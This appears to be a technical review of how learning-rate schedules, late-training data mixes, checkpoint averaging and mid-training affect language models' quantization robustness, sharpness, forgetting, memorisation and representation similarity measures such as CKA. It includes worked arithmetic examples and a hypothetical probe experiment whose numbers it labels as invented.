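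One experiment isolated the effect of the learning rate schedule by training models with 160 million weights on a single corpus of educational web text. One model ran to 100 billion tokens, and extra decays branched off from that run at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. Quantization error rose slowly while the learning rate was constant and jumped during every decay. All the decayed models ended with about the same error, even though the longest run used roughly eight times as much text as the shortest. Two other rounding methods gave similar curves. Since the data mix never changed, decay alone was enough to produce the jump.

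Kumar and colleagues argued in 2024, as did Ouyang and colleagues, that quantization harms a model more the longer it trains. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the same trend with cosine schedules. With WSD, the harm grew more slowly at 70 million weights and not at all at 160 million, so they attribute most of the earlier trend to the schedule. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that quantization hurt their 60-million-weight models more after longer training. But they lowered the peak learning rate for longer runs, from 10 × 10⁻⁴ at 12 billion tokens to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 192 billion, and a lower peak rate raises quantization error by itself, so their results don't settle the dispute.

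Small updates alone may not explain the damage, because the peak learning rate also matters. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs, peak rates of 1 × 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ gave similar losses before quantization, but the model trained with the higher rate degraded less when quantized. One cosine run with a high peak also had a lower quantization error than WSD runs, even though its own rate decayed rapidly. The team concludes that quantization error depends on more than the learning rate at any single point, and cautions that in OLMo 2 the rate itself "may not directly cause this degradation". They also tested whether the growth of gradients near the end of training was an intermediate cause, but an optimiser that limits this growth left the quantization error almost unchanged. The controlled runs show that decay triggers the jump in quantization error, but they don't identify the mechanism.

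### Sharpness during decay

Sharpness is the leading candidate. If a change moves the weights by Δ, and training has already made the gradient small, then

rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. For a single weight, a rounding error of 0.03 raises the loss by 0.0045 if the curvature is 10, and by 0.0135 on a sharper landscape where the curvature is 30. Watts and colleagues apply the same formula to fine-tuning, where Δ is the total change in the weights.

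Researchers summarise sharpness either by the largest curvature in any direction or by the sum of the curvatures in all directions (the trace of the Hessian). In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' training runs of a 160-million-parameter model, the largest curvature surged whenever the learning rate decayed. It also rose early on, while the learning rate was still constant, but the other 24 curvatures they tracked stayed low until the decay. The trace held steady until the decay, then jumped, much as the quantization error did.

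Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared learning rate schedules in a 1B-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of the same corpus. The trace was two to three times higher with decay than with a constant rate. This comparison also isolates the effect of the schedule, in a model large enough to be useful.

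Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness indirectly in bigger public models by adding a tiny amount of random noise to every weight and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. On Pythia 14M, where they could also calculate the largest curvature directly, the two measures followed each other closely. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, the estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the decay.

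A standard result on gradient descent suggests why. In a direction with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights can't settle. This limit rises from 2,000 at η = 0.001 to 20,000 at η = 0.0001, so lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle where the curvature is higher. Rofin and colleagues caution that no one has proved that language models follow the 2/η rule, since they are trained on noisy batches and usually with Adam.

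### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on conversations often makes it worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining can worsen this forgetting, so that the fine-tuned model ends up weaker even though the base model is better. They named this catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues argue that it happens because the falling learning rate sharpens the model, not because of the number of tokens alone.

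Successive checkpoints were fine-tuned for 500 steps on a dataset of assistant conversations. At high fine-tuning learning rates, accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks dropped more for later checkpoints. In SmolLM3, the drop suddenly became larger where the pretraining learning rate began to decay.

Controlled runs by Yano and colleagues support the view that the learning rate schedule itself affects performance after fine-tuning. They pretrained 8B models on the same data with different schedules and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model. The constant-rate model scored 0.8 points below the best decayed model before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best one afterwards. They then added a mid-training stage on the Dolmino mix, starting from the constant-rate model. Decaying the rate during this stage, rather than keeping it constant, raised the benchmark average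 by 2.1 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. Both branches used the same late data, so the difference comes from the learning rate. The effect was smaller at 1B, where decay during mid-training lowered the average after fine-tuning by 0.8 points, a gap small enough that it could be partly chance.

Rofin and colleagues also looked inside the models, using principal angles to measure how far fine-tuning moves the representations. They ran the same text through a checkpoint and its fine-tuned version, and for each one found the k directions in the residual stream along which the activations varied most. Each set of k directions spans a subspace, such as a line or a plane. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors at right angles to that first pair,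 and so on up to k. The team reports the mean:

mean principal angle = (1/k) × Σ arccos σᵢ

Here σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of dot products between the two sets of directions. For example, with k = 2, the base model's main directions might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the fine-tuned model's might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The two planes share the first direction, so σ₁ = 1 and the first angle is 0. The second directions have a dot product of 0.8, so σ₂ = 0.8 and the second angle is about 37 degrees. The mean angle is about 18 degrees.

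At four layers of SmolLM3, the mean angle between the main directions of the base and fine-tuned models stayed constant for checkpoints from the constant learning rate phase and rose sharply for those from the decay phase. The same fine-tuning procedure therefore changed these directions more when it started from a decay-phase checkpoint than from an earlier one.

The fine-tuning learning rate has a similar effect. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoint to the same training loss at different learning rates, higher rates led to larger angles and more forgetting. To find out why, they examined individual updates and found that doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in angle but less than doubled the fall in loss. Larger steps therefore changed the angle more for the same reduction in loss. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising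 the learning rate.

The evidence that decay caused SmolLM3's sharpening is mainly that the two coincided. To test whether decay was the cause, Rofin and colleagues trained the checkpoint from step 3.8 million for another 2,000 steps in two branches. One branch kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. They expected only the second branch to become sharper, but sharpness followed similar curves in both and seemed to fall slightly.

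They don't treat this as a refutation because they used a different dataset from SmolLM3's own mix, which may have disturbed the sharpness, and because 2,000 steps may be too few to track it reliably. At 2 million tokens per step, the whole decay covered only 2 billion tokens. The experiment took more than 50 hours on four GPUs, so they stopped there and say they can't claim causality. The causal evidence is stronger for the smaller models, where Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues and Yano and colleagues changed the schedule directly and saw sharpness rise.

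### Making decayed models less fragile

Developers can reduce the fragility without giving up decay. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the decay in models with 60 million weights. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest decay they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning a new coding dataset and keeping earlier abilities. Higher peak learning rates also helped, even when they made the base model worse.

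Watts and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that aims to reduce sharpness directly. Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. This roughly doubles the computation in each step. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained entirely with SAM, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at the same fine-tuning loss.

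Using SAM only during the decay kept much of this benefit with about a tenth of the extra compute. The team then mid-trained an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion tokens of Dolmino, once with SAM and once with AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay. Both runs used the same data mix and learning rate schedule.

| Mid-training method | Average of ten benchmarks | Average after 4-bit rounding | GSM8K | GSM8K after 4-bit rounding |
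|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

Watts and colleagues describe this as 40% less damage from rounding, measured from the AdamW model's original score. About four fifths of the gap between the two rounded models comes from GSM8K, so the advantage on the other nine benchmarks is much smaller. SAM also reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% on another and 35% on general instructions, but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on music data.

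Another option is to average checkpoints from a constant-rate run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did this with their 160-million-parameter model, averaging five checkpoints at a time. The averaged models had a higher loss than the decayed models before rounding, but a lower loss than any of them after 3-bit rounding. They also lay in flatter regions of the loss landscape. This suggests that averaging leaves a model less fragile than decay does.

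Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, found that weight averaging had a similar advantage over two decay schedules at 1.3 billion parameters, with the largest gain at 2 bits. They also showed that the best way to average depends on the number of bits. An equal average of ten checkpoints keeps 10% of the noise variance, but its checkpoints are 4.5 saves old on average. Giving linearly more weight to recent checkpoints cuts the average age to 3 saves and keeps about 13% of the variance. In their theory, the penalty for rounding is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)², where b is the number of bits, so it is 25 times larger at 2 bits than at 4. In their smallest model, the equal average did better at 2 bits and the linearly weighted average did better at 4.

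### Probes fitted before or after decay

These teams measured loss, benchmark scores and sharpness, and Rofin and colleagues measured the angles between each checkpoint and its fine-tuned version. Those angles don't show how far a model's directions move during the decay itself. None of the teams tested whether a probe still works after decay, fine-tuning or rounding.

These findings do suggest that a direction fitted just after decay will carry over less well to the fine-tuned assistant than one fitted and tested in the same way before decay. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to a checkpoint from the constant-learning-rate phase, fine-tunes that checkpoint and finds that the probe still works. The result could be too optimistic for the released model, because the same fine-tuning would change a decayed model's representations more. If the researcher applies the original probe to the released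 model, it has to still work after both decay and fine-tuning.

Principal angles can also miss changes that affect a probe. In the earlier example, training swapped the two numbers in every activation and the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but both models' activations still filled the same plane, so every principal angle would be zero. The measure also ignores any concept whose direction lies outside the k directions with the most variance. Rofin and colleagues partly checked for such problems in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model, by comparing the angles with changes in sparse autoencoder features during fine-tuning. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated, which makes the angles more credible as a general measure of change but is little evidence about any single direction.

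The link to probes is even weaker for rounding, because a higher loss after rounding shows that the output changed but not which activations changed. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) measures the error that rounding adds to the residual stream of the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. The relative error at the last layer was 6.7 times smaller with trained weights than with random ones, so training makes activations much more robust to rounding. How much of that robustness a model loses during decay is unknown. The effect on a probe would also depend on the direction of the error. With the earlier truth direction of (2, 0), an activation error of (0.5, 0) shifts the probe's score by 1, while an error of (0, 0.5) leaves it unchanged.

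## Experiments that vary the schedule and the late data separately

Walsh and colleagues used the same decay schedule on seven data mixes, and Yano and colleagues varied the learning rate while keeping the late mix fixed. Each design isolates one factor, but neither can show whether new data have a different effect at a high learning rate than at a low one. Testing that requires a crossed experiment, which pairs every schedule with every data mix.

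Varying the schedule and the late data separately takes at least four training runs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes such an experiment. The runs used a cosine or a WSD schedule, each with and without a larger share of curated data, such as books and academic papers, in the last tenth of training. In the WSD runs, that tenth was also the decay phase. The WSD run with extra curated data had the highest average score over six benchmarks, 38.10. Under the cosine schedule, the extra curated data slightly lowered the score.

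Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a model needs time to adapt when its data change, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. Arithmetic supports the conjecture. If both schedules end at a tenth of the peak and the WSD decay is linear, the learning rate over the last tenth of training averages 55% of the peak under WSD and about 11% under cosine. The model therefore gets about five times as much total update from the curated data under WSD. Still, a slight drop between single runs could be chance, and the team says it plans further tests.

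In the same project, the team also ran two decays of 50,000 steps from one constant-rate checkpoint, using the same schedule and changing only the data mix, which included 7% instruction data in one run. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.75 to 51.21 and GSM8K from 12.81 to 28.89, but lowered HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 63.21 to 57.80. Much earlier in training, between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the MMLU score had jumped from about 26 to 33 while the learning rate and data mix both stayed constant, and the team can't explain why. A sudden change between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that either decay or new data caused it.

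### Why the last data can count least

The learning rate scales every update, so it acts as a weight on each batch. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that developers save their best data for the end of training, when this weight is smallest.

Suppose a run has 100 steps, every gradient has size 1, the peak learning rate is 1, and the last 10 steps use the best data. Adding up the learning rates in each part of the run gives the total size of the updates from that part.

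| Treatment of the learning rate | Sum over 100 steps | Sum over last 10 steps | Share from the best data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| WSD, linear to a third of the peak over the last 20 steps | 93.3 | 5.0 | 5.4% |
| WSD, linear to zero over the last 20 steps | 90 | 2.5 | 2.8% |
| Cosine to zero | 50 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| Constant, then an equal average of six checkpoints two steps apart | 95 | 5.0 | 5.3% |

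This counts only update sizes. Real gradients vary in size and direction, Adam rescales them, and later training can undo what the model learned from earlier batches.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea on models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. A small classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to instruction data and popular explanatory posts on Reddit. The team presented the same documents in random order, or in ascending or descending order of score. At a constant learning rate, ascending order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text than random order. This advantage was smaller under WSD and smaller still under cosine. It also shrank as the team lengthened the WSD decay from 6% of the run to 18% and 37%, or lowered the final learning rate.

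The held-out text consisted of the highest-scoring documents, which favours any run that ends on similar text. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, which are a fairer test.

| Treatment of the learning rate | Random order | Worst to best | Effect of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to near zero | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| WSD to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with a weighted average of the last six checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

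Sorting the data slightly hurt the model under WSD and helped it under a constant rate with averaging. The cosine result doesn't fit the theory well, because sorting raised the score even though cosine gives the best data the smallest updates of all. It is also the opposite of the cosine result in the Bilibili test. Differences of half a point may be mostly noise, so I wouldn't draw much from either result.

 

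Luo and colleagues call the combination in the last row curriculum model averaging. On these data it beat the best conventional run, WSD with random order, by only 0.39 points. The gain was larger in a setting closer to mid-training, where 5 billion tokens of better text followed 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text. Sorting and averaging raised the benchmark average there from 47.49 to 48.69. Averaging with a milder decay, to about a third of the peak learning rate, did better still. Luo and colleagues report that gain as 1.64 points in one place and 1.68 in another.

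The method was less reliable when the team sorted documents by a different quality score. It scored 1.54 points higher than a WSD run on the same sorted data on the four least noisy benchmarks, but 0.21 points lower on the average of all eight.

Wasted late data can't be the whole explanation either. In the mid-training setting, sorting only the last 5 billion tokens brought no gain, even with a constant learning rate and averaging (47.45, compared with 47.71 unsorted). The benefit appeared only when the team also sorted the earlier, poorer text. They suggest that sorting this text helps the model forget the worst documents, because those come first.

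Luo and colleagues present averaging as a way to reduce noise without shrinking the updates, but it also gives the newest updates less weight. One of their comparisons suggests this matters. Checkpoint weights that imitate a steep decay put 42% on the oldest checkpoint and 5% on the newest. The resulting model scored 50.68, compared with 50.94 for equal weights.

The length of the decay or averaging window may therefore matter more than the choice between the two methods. In a simplified two-dimensional model with M training steps on sorted data, Luo and colleagues prove that a decay over the last tenth of the run leaves a large error however long the run is. If the decay covers only about M^(2/3) steps, the error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/3), and averaging over a window of that length does about as well. For a million steps, M^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the run. The model puts random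 order at a disadvantage, though. Its data are centred halfway between the starting point and the best solution, so training in random order moves toward the wrong point at any learning rate.

A larger comparison comes from Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 439 billion tokens, then continued from that checkpoint on another 960 billion in three ways:

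- random order with a decaying learning rate
- worst-to-best order with a decaying learning rate
- worst-to-best order with a decay that stops early, a constant rate after that, and an average of six checkpoints

The team estimates that the random-order recipe would need 1.65 times as much compute to match the second model and 2.40 times as much to match the third. Sorting therefore helped even with decay, unlike in the smaller WSD test. None of the three variants combines random order with averaging, so the increase from 1.65 to 2.40 may come from averaging alone. The third model kept its lead over the first after the team fine-tuned both on the same data, which suggests that choices about late training can affect the finished assistant.

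### When the new data enter and when decay begins

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies the timing of both changes in more than 250 runs. Its main model has 630 million weights and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text. For each percentage, they changed only the timing of the mathematical text. At 10%, for example, it could fill the last tenth of this additional training, or be mixed equally with web text over the last fifth.

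When the learning rate fell throughout the period, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for a block of pure mathematics at the end. When the rate stayed constant, the ranking reversed and the pure block did best. The same reversal occurred in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 3 billion weights for each token.

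The toy count explains most of this. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 100 steps. Training on pure mathematics for the last 10 steps gives mathematics a total update of 0.5, a mix that is half mathematics for the last 20 steps gives it 1, and a 10% share throughout gives it 5. At a constant rate of 1, all three give it 10. With equal totals, the latest data have the advantage because the model has had the least time to forget them.

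*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures this retention by running the finished model on its old training batches in their original order and plotting the loss on each one. A lower loss means the model retained that batch better. The researchers then retrained models with the same high-quality data placed in different tenths of the run. The data worked best where the curve had been lowest, which can be well before the end of training if the learning rate drops in steps.

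With AdamW, the curve's shape depends on how quickly weight decay fades old updates. An update fades to about 37% of its original size after 33,000 steps with OLMo 2's weight decay and a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Runs with different learning rates, batch sizes or weight decay gave the same curve if their updates took the same time to fade.

A developer can get both large updates and low noise by changing the data first and lowering the learning rate later. In all 19 sweeps in the 2026 scheduling study, the lowest mathematics loss came from decaying the rate over only the last 10% to 40% of the period with the new mathematics data. This beat both a constant rate and a decay that began when the new data entered. In the 630-million-weight model, the best decay covered 40% of that period after an abrupt switch and 20% after a gradual one. The period was twice as long with the gradual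 switch, so the two decays lasted about the same number of steps. The result held when the researchers replaced mathematics with code in the mixture-of-experts model.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 start their final decay and the new mix at the same time, which is one of the options that did worse in these sweeps. For anyone studying the models' internals, it matters more that the same data can have a larger or smaller effect depending on the learning rate, so no single figure for "the effect of the late mix" would apply to every schedule.

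### Memorisation during the cooldown

Another way to study the effects of late data is to test how well a model reproduces its training text. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* follows OLMo 2 13B through pretraining, the final anneal (or cooldown) and the merging of several annealed models. The researchers measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to training passages. They also tested extraction, which means giving the checkpoint the start of a passage and seeing whether it produces the rest.

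Passages that appeared more often in training were easier to memorise. But data from the cooldown were significantly easier to extract than earlier data, even though the model had seen them fewer times. Recency therefore mattered more than repetition, despite the falling learning rate. This fits Ettinger and colleagues' concern about leaked benchmark questions in mid-training better than the Pythia result does, since a passage's position made no difference in Pythia.

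But the cooldown also changes the kind of text the model sees. Encyclopaedia articles and synthetic mathematics may be easier to memorise than web pages at any point in training. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) found that recency alone did not determine what models memorised when they saw their data several times. The models memorised different subsets of the data in separate bursts, apparently as they learned the patterns in each. Researchers could separate recency from content in OLMo 2 by placing the same passages in the main run and in the cooldown, with equal numbers of repeats.

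Judging by its loss, the merged model seemed to overfit less, yet training text was often easier to extract from it than from any of the models merged to make it. The two measures can diverge because loss depends on the probability of each correct token, while extraction may depend only on whether that token ranks first. Suppose a model gives nine correct tokens in a ten-token passage a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.40, with a wrong token at 0.50 in that last position. If the model always picks the most likely token, extraction fails, though the average loss is only 0.10. If merging changes the nine probabilities to 0.85 and the tenth to 0.55, the average loss doubles to 0.21, but extraction succeeds because every correct token now ranks first.

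It is an open question whether this happens in OLMo 2, but an audit that tests only the individual annealed models for memorised private data could miss passages that the released average of those models reproduces.

### The missing test of representations

These experiments compare models by loss, benchmark scores and memorisation. They show that schedule and data interact, but not whether a truth direction moves, a probe becomes more accurate or a new feature forms. An experiment that crossed schedules with data mixes and measured the models' representations would test this.

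It could start from one constant-rate checkpoint, perhaps from Olmicro if one of its models has a suitable stable phase. Researchers would train four branches on the same number of tokens, with the same batch size and context length. In each branch, they would apply the old probe and fit a new one. The AUROCs for the new probes might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Learning rate | Old data mix | New data mix |
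|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Decay to zero | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Decay adds 0.05 to AUROC on the old mix and 0.11 on the new one, so the interaction is 0.06. It can't be seen by comparing only the first and last cells. The team would need to repeat each branch with several data orders to know whether 0.06 is more than noise. They should also compare the directions themselves, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and a branch that starts near that limit could seem unaffected.

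The team could also average checkpoints from each constant branch to check for noise reduction. A checkpoint halfway through each constant branch would help separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of the size of the updates, because a linear decay to zero has the same summed learning rate as a constant rate over half as many steps.

Some of this work can begin with existing models. Bilibili has released a checkpoint from before the decay, a final model trained with instruction data during the decay, and a control model trained without it. Researchers could probe the last two to test the effect of instruction data under the same schedule. The Puro-2B team has also released ten checkpoints, including variants of its recipe.

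Developers could make the comparison easier in ordinary training runs by changing the data first and starting the decay later, as the scheduling study recommends for performance. A checkpoint saved just before the decay would then come from a model that had trained on the new data at the peak learning rate. Researchers could compare it with the checkpoint before the data change and with the final model to examine the two changes separately. Training continues in both intervals, so they would still need a branch that stays on the old mix to rule out changes that further training would have caused anyway.

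## How mid-training mixes change representations

Two teams have compared a model's activations with and without a specialised data mix. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained finished base models and measured what changed at each layer. Their results combine the effects of new data, extra training and a new learning rate schedule. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, isolated the effect of the data by training small models from scratch on the same learning rate schedule, with and without the specialised data.

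### Mid-training finished models

Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion tokens each of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is trained to make the successful ones more likely. The average score of IBM's Granite-3.3 8B on mathematics, code and science rose from 11.19 to 29.48 after mid-training and to 41.76 after reinforcement learning. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base models helped much less.

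Because these models had already finished pretraining, mid-training first raised the learning rate again, to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then lowered it to a tenth of that. No control run used the same schedule on ordinary web text.

### What CKA measures

To compare activations, Runwal and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Two checkpoints read the same texts. For each text, the researchers average the residual stream over all tokens, which gives one vector per text. They stack these vectors as the rows of a table, X for one checkpoint and Y for the other, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Linear CKA is then

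CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each text had only one number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two checkpoints. With more numbers, it measures how far the two checkpoints arrange the texts in the same pattern.

Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. CKA would be exactly 1 in the earlier example of the swapped numbers, even though the old probe failed there.

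CKA can also miss a real loss of information. Suppose four texts have the activations (6, 1), (6, −1), (−6, 1) and (−6, −1), where the first number separates mathematics from prose and the second separates true from false. Further training then sets the second number to zero. XᵀX has 144 and 4 on its diagonal, while YᵀY and YᵀX both have 144 and 0, so

CKA = 144² / (√(144² + 4²) × 144) ≈ 0.9996

Two representations can have an almost perfect CKA similarity score even if no probe can tell true statements from false ones in one of them. Cloos, Li and colleagues show mathematically in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) that CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. They also adjusted random data until its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains came close to 1. For one set of recordings, the adjusted data still held less information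 about the monkeys' task than the recordings.

A low CKA score can also be misleading. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that researchers can manipulate CKA without changing what a network does. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving one input's activations in one of two identical sets can push the score almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate.

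Small samples inflate centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for the score of unrelated random data, which reduces to P / (P + N + 1) when both tables have N texts and P numbers per text. PRISM used 200 texts per source, so a residual stream of 4,096 numbers would score about 0.95 by chance. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which should reduce this inflation, and some of PRISM's scores are far below 0.95. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version that gives about zero for unrelated data, but PRISM gives the standard formula.

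### Where the activations changed

Mid-training changed the late layers most, but the size of the change depended on the model and the text. In Granite-3.3, CKA between the base and mid-trained models was lowest at the last of 40 layers, where it was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text but 0.63 on GSM8K mathematics problems. In Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba layers in place of most attention layers, CKA on GSM8K fell to 0.41 at layer 48 of 52 and rose to 0.75 at the last layer, where CKA on Wikipedia was 0.93.

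LLaMA-3.1 8B didn't fit this pattern. Its lowest score was on web text, 0.71 at layer 29, compared with 0.78 on GSM8K. A mix rich in mathematics therefore doesn't always change activations on mathematics the most. Runwal and colleagues suspect that the models differ here because of their pretraining data, which they couldn't access.

Other studies of later training also find the largest changes near the output. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds them in roughly the last tenth of layers in four fine-tuned models. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that, of several corpora used to train Llama-3-8B further, scientific papers moved the last layer furthest from the base model. Larger shifts in that layer were associated with worse predictions on held-out text, so a large change in CKA does not indicate a better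 model.

An audit's choice of text matters as much as its choice of layer. A probe tested only on encyclopaedia articles could seem stable in Granite even if it failed on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' representations as measured by CKA. Scores between the mid-trained and final models stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three sources of text. The lowest value in the team's summary is 0.9993. Over the same stage, LLaMA's success rate on 200 held-out mathematics problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6%, so CKA can stay almost unchanged when behaviour changes a lot.

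The CKA measurements may have missed some of the change. Averaging over tokens dilutes changes at a single token, and the inputs contained only the problems, not the long answers the models had learned to write. Short prompts also can't show changes that appear only in long documents. On a test of retrieval from 128,000-token inputs, Granite's score dropped from 59.09 to 6.46 after mid-training on mathematics and code.

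Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry that mid-training creates. They don't report CKA for reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, but the weights changed about as little in that case, so CKA would probably have stayed close to 1 there too. If so, the result has little to do with mid-training. The result also doesn't show whether a particular direction survives. The truth probes on OLMo 3 test that more directly.

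### Counting changed weights

PRISM counts a weight as changed if it moves by more than 1% of its original value. By this measure, mid-training changed over 90% of the weights and reinforcement learning about 5%. For Granite, the paper gives the share of weights unchanged by mid-training as 9.3% in one place and 3.5% in another. Runwal and colleagues interpret the results to mean that mid-training restructures the whole network, while reinforcement learning makes "surgical" refinements.

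But the two stages also used very different learning rates and numbers of steps. The weight change in the table is the length of the total change divided by the length of the original weights.

| Stage | Peak learning rate | Steps | Decay | Weight change, Granite-3.3 | Weight change, Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 | Cosine to a tenth | 0.175 | 0.112 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | Linear | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

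If every step moved each weight up or down at random by the current learning rate, which is roughly the size of an Adam update, the typical distance travelled would be the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. That gives about 0.005 for mid-training and 0.000009 for reinforcement learning if the rate ends at zero, a ratio of about 550. The measured ratios are 580 for Granite and 370 for Nemotron-H, so the learning rates and step counts can account for most of the gap.

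The same calculation roughly reproduces the counts. A move of 0.005 changes a weight of 0.02 by 25%, which is above the 1% threshold, and a move of 0.000009 changes it by less than 0.05%, which is below it.

Weight decay alone could also take mid-training over the threshold. PRISM used the same weight decay as OLMo 2, and the learning rates in its mid-training run add up to about 0.69. A weight would therefore shrink by 6.6% even if the model learned nothing from the data.

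Runwal and colleagues also report that most of the change during reinforcement learning came early. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had moved 80% of their final distance by step 400. A learning rate that decays linearly to zero over 1,000 steps would give 64% if every update pointed the same way and 89% if the updates were random, so the early concentration is roughly what the falling learning rate would produce.

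### Rounding and the size of each step

Numerical precision also affects the count of changed weights. Most training runs compute in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a weight w has to move by roughly |w|/256 before its rounded value changes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same.

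A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before a bf16 checkpoint shows any difference. At PRISM's peak learning rate for reinforcement learning, that takes about 156 steps in the same direction, while at its peak mid-training rate it takes two. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps add up until they are large enough to appear in bf16.

PRISM's counts at other thresholds for Granite show how much depends on the cut-off.

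| A weight counts as unchanged if it moved by less than | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 82.3% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 20.1% | 99.5% |

If the team compared bf16 checkpoints, as is usual for released models, any stored weight that changed must have moved by at least about 0.4%, so the first row counts weights that didn't change at all. Reinforcement learning would then have changed about 18% of the stored weights. The 1% threshold leaves out the 13% that moved by only one or two of the smallest possible steps.

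Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning changes so few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at least 68.5% of weights stayed the same in every model examined, and attributes this mainly to training on text similar to what the model already produces. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that small learning rates and rounding are the main cause, and cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the effect disappears in pure 32-bit training. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports them with the finding that, when training updates bf16 weights directly, the share of updates that survive rounding grows with the learning rate.

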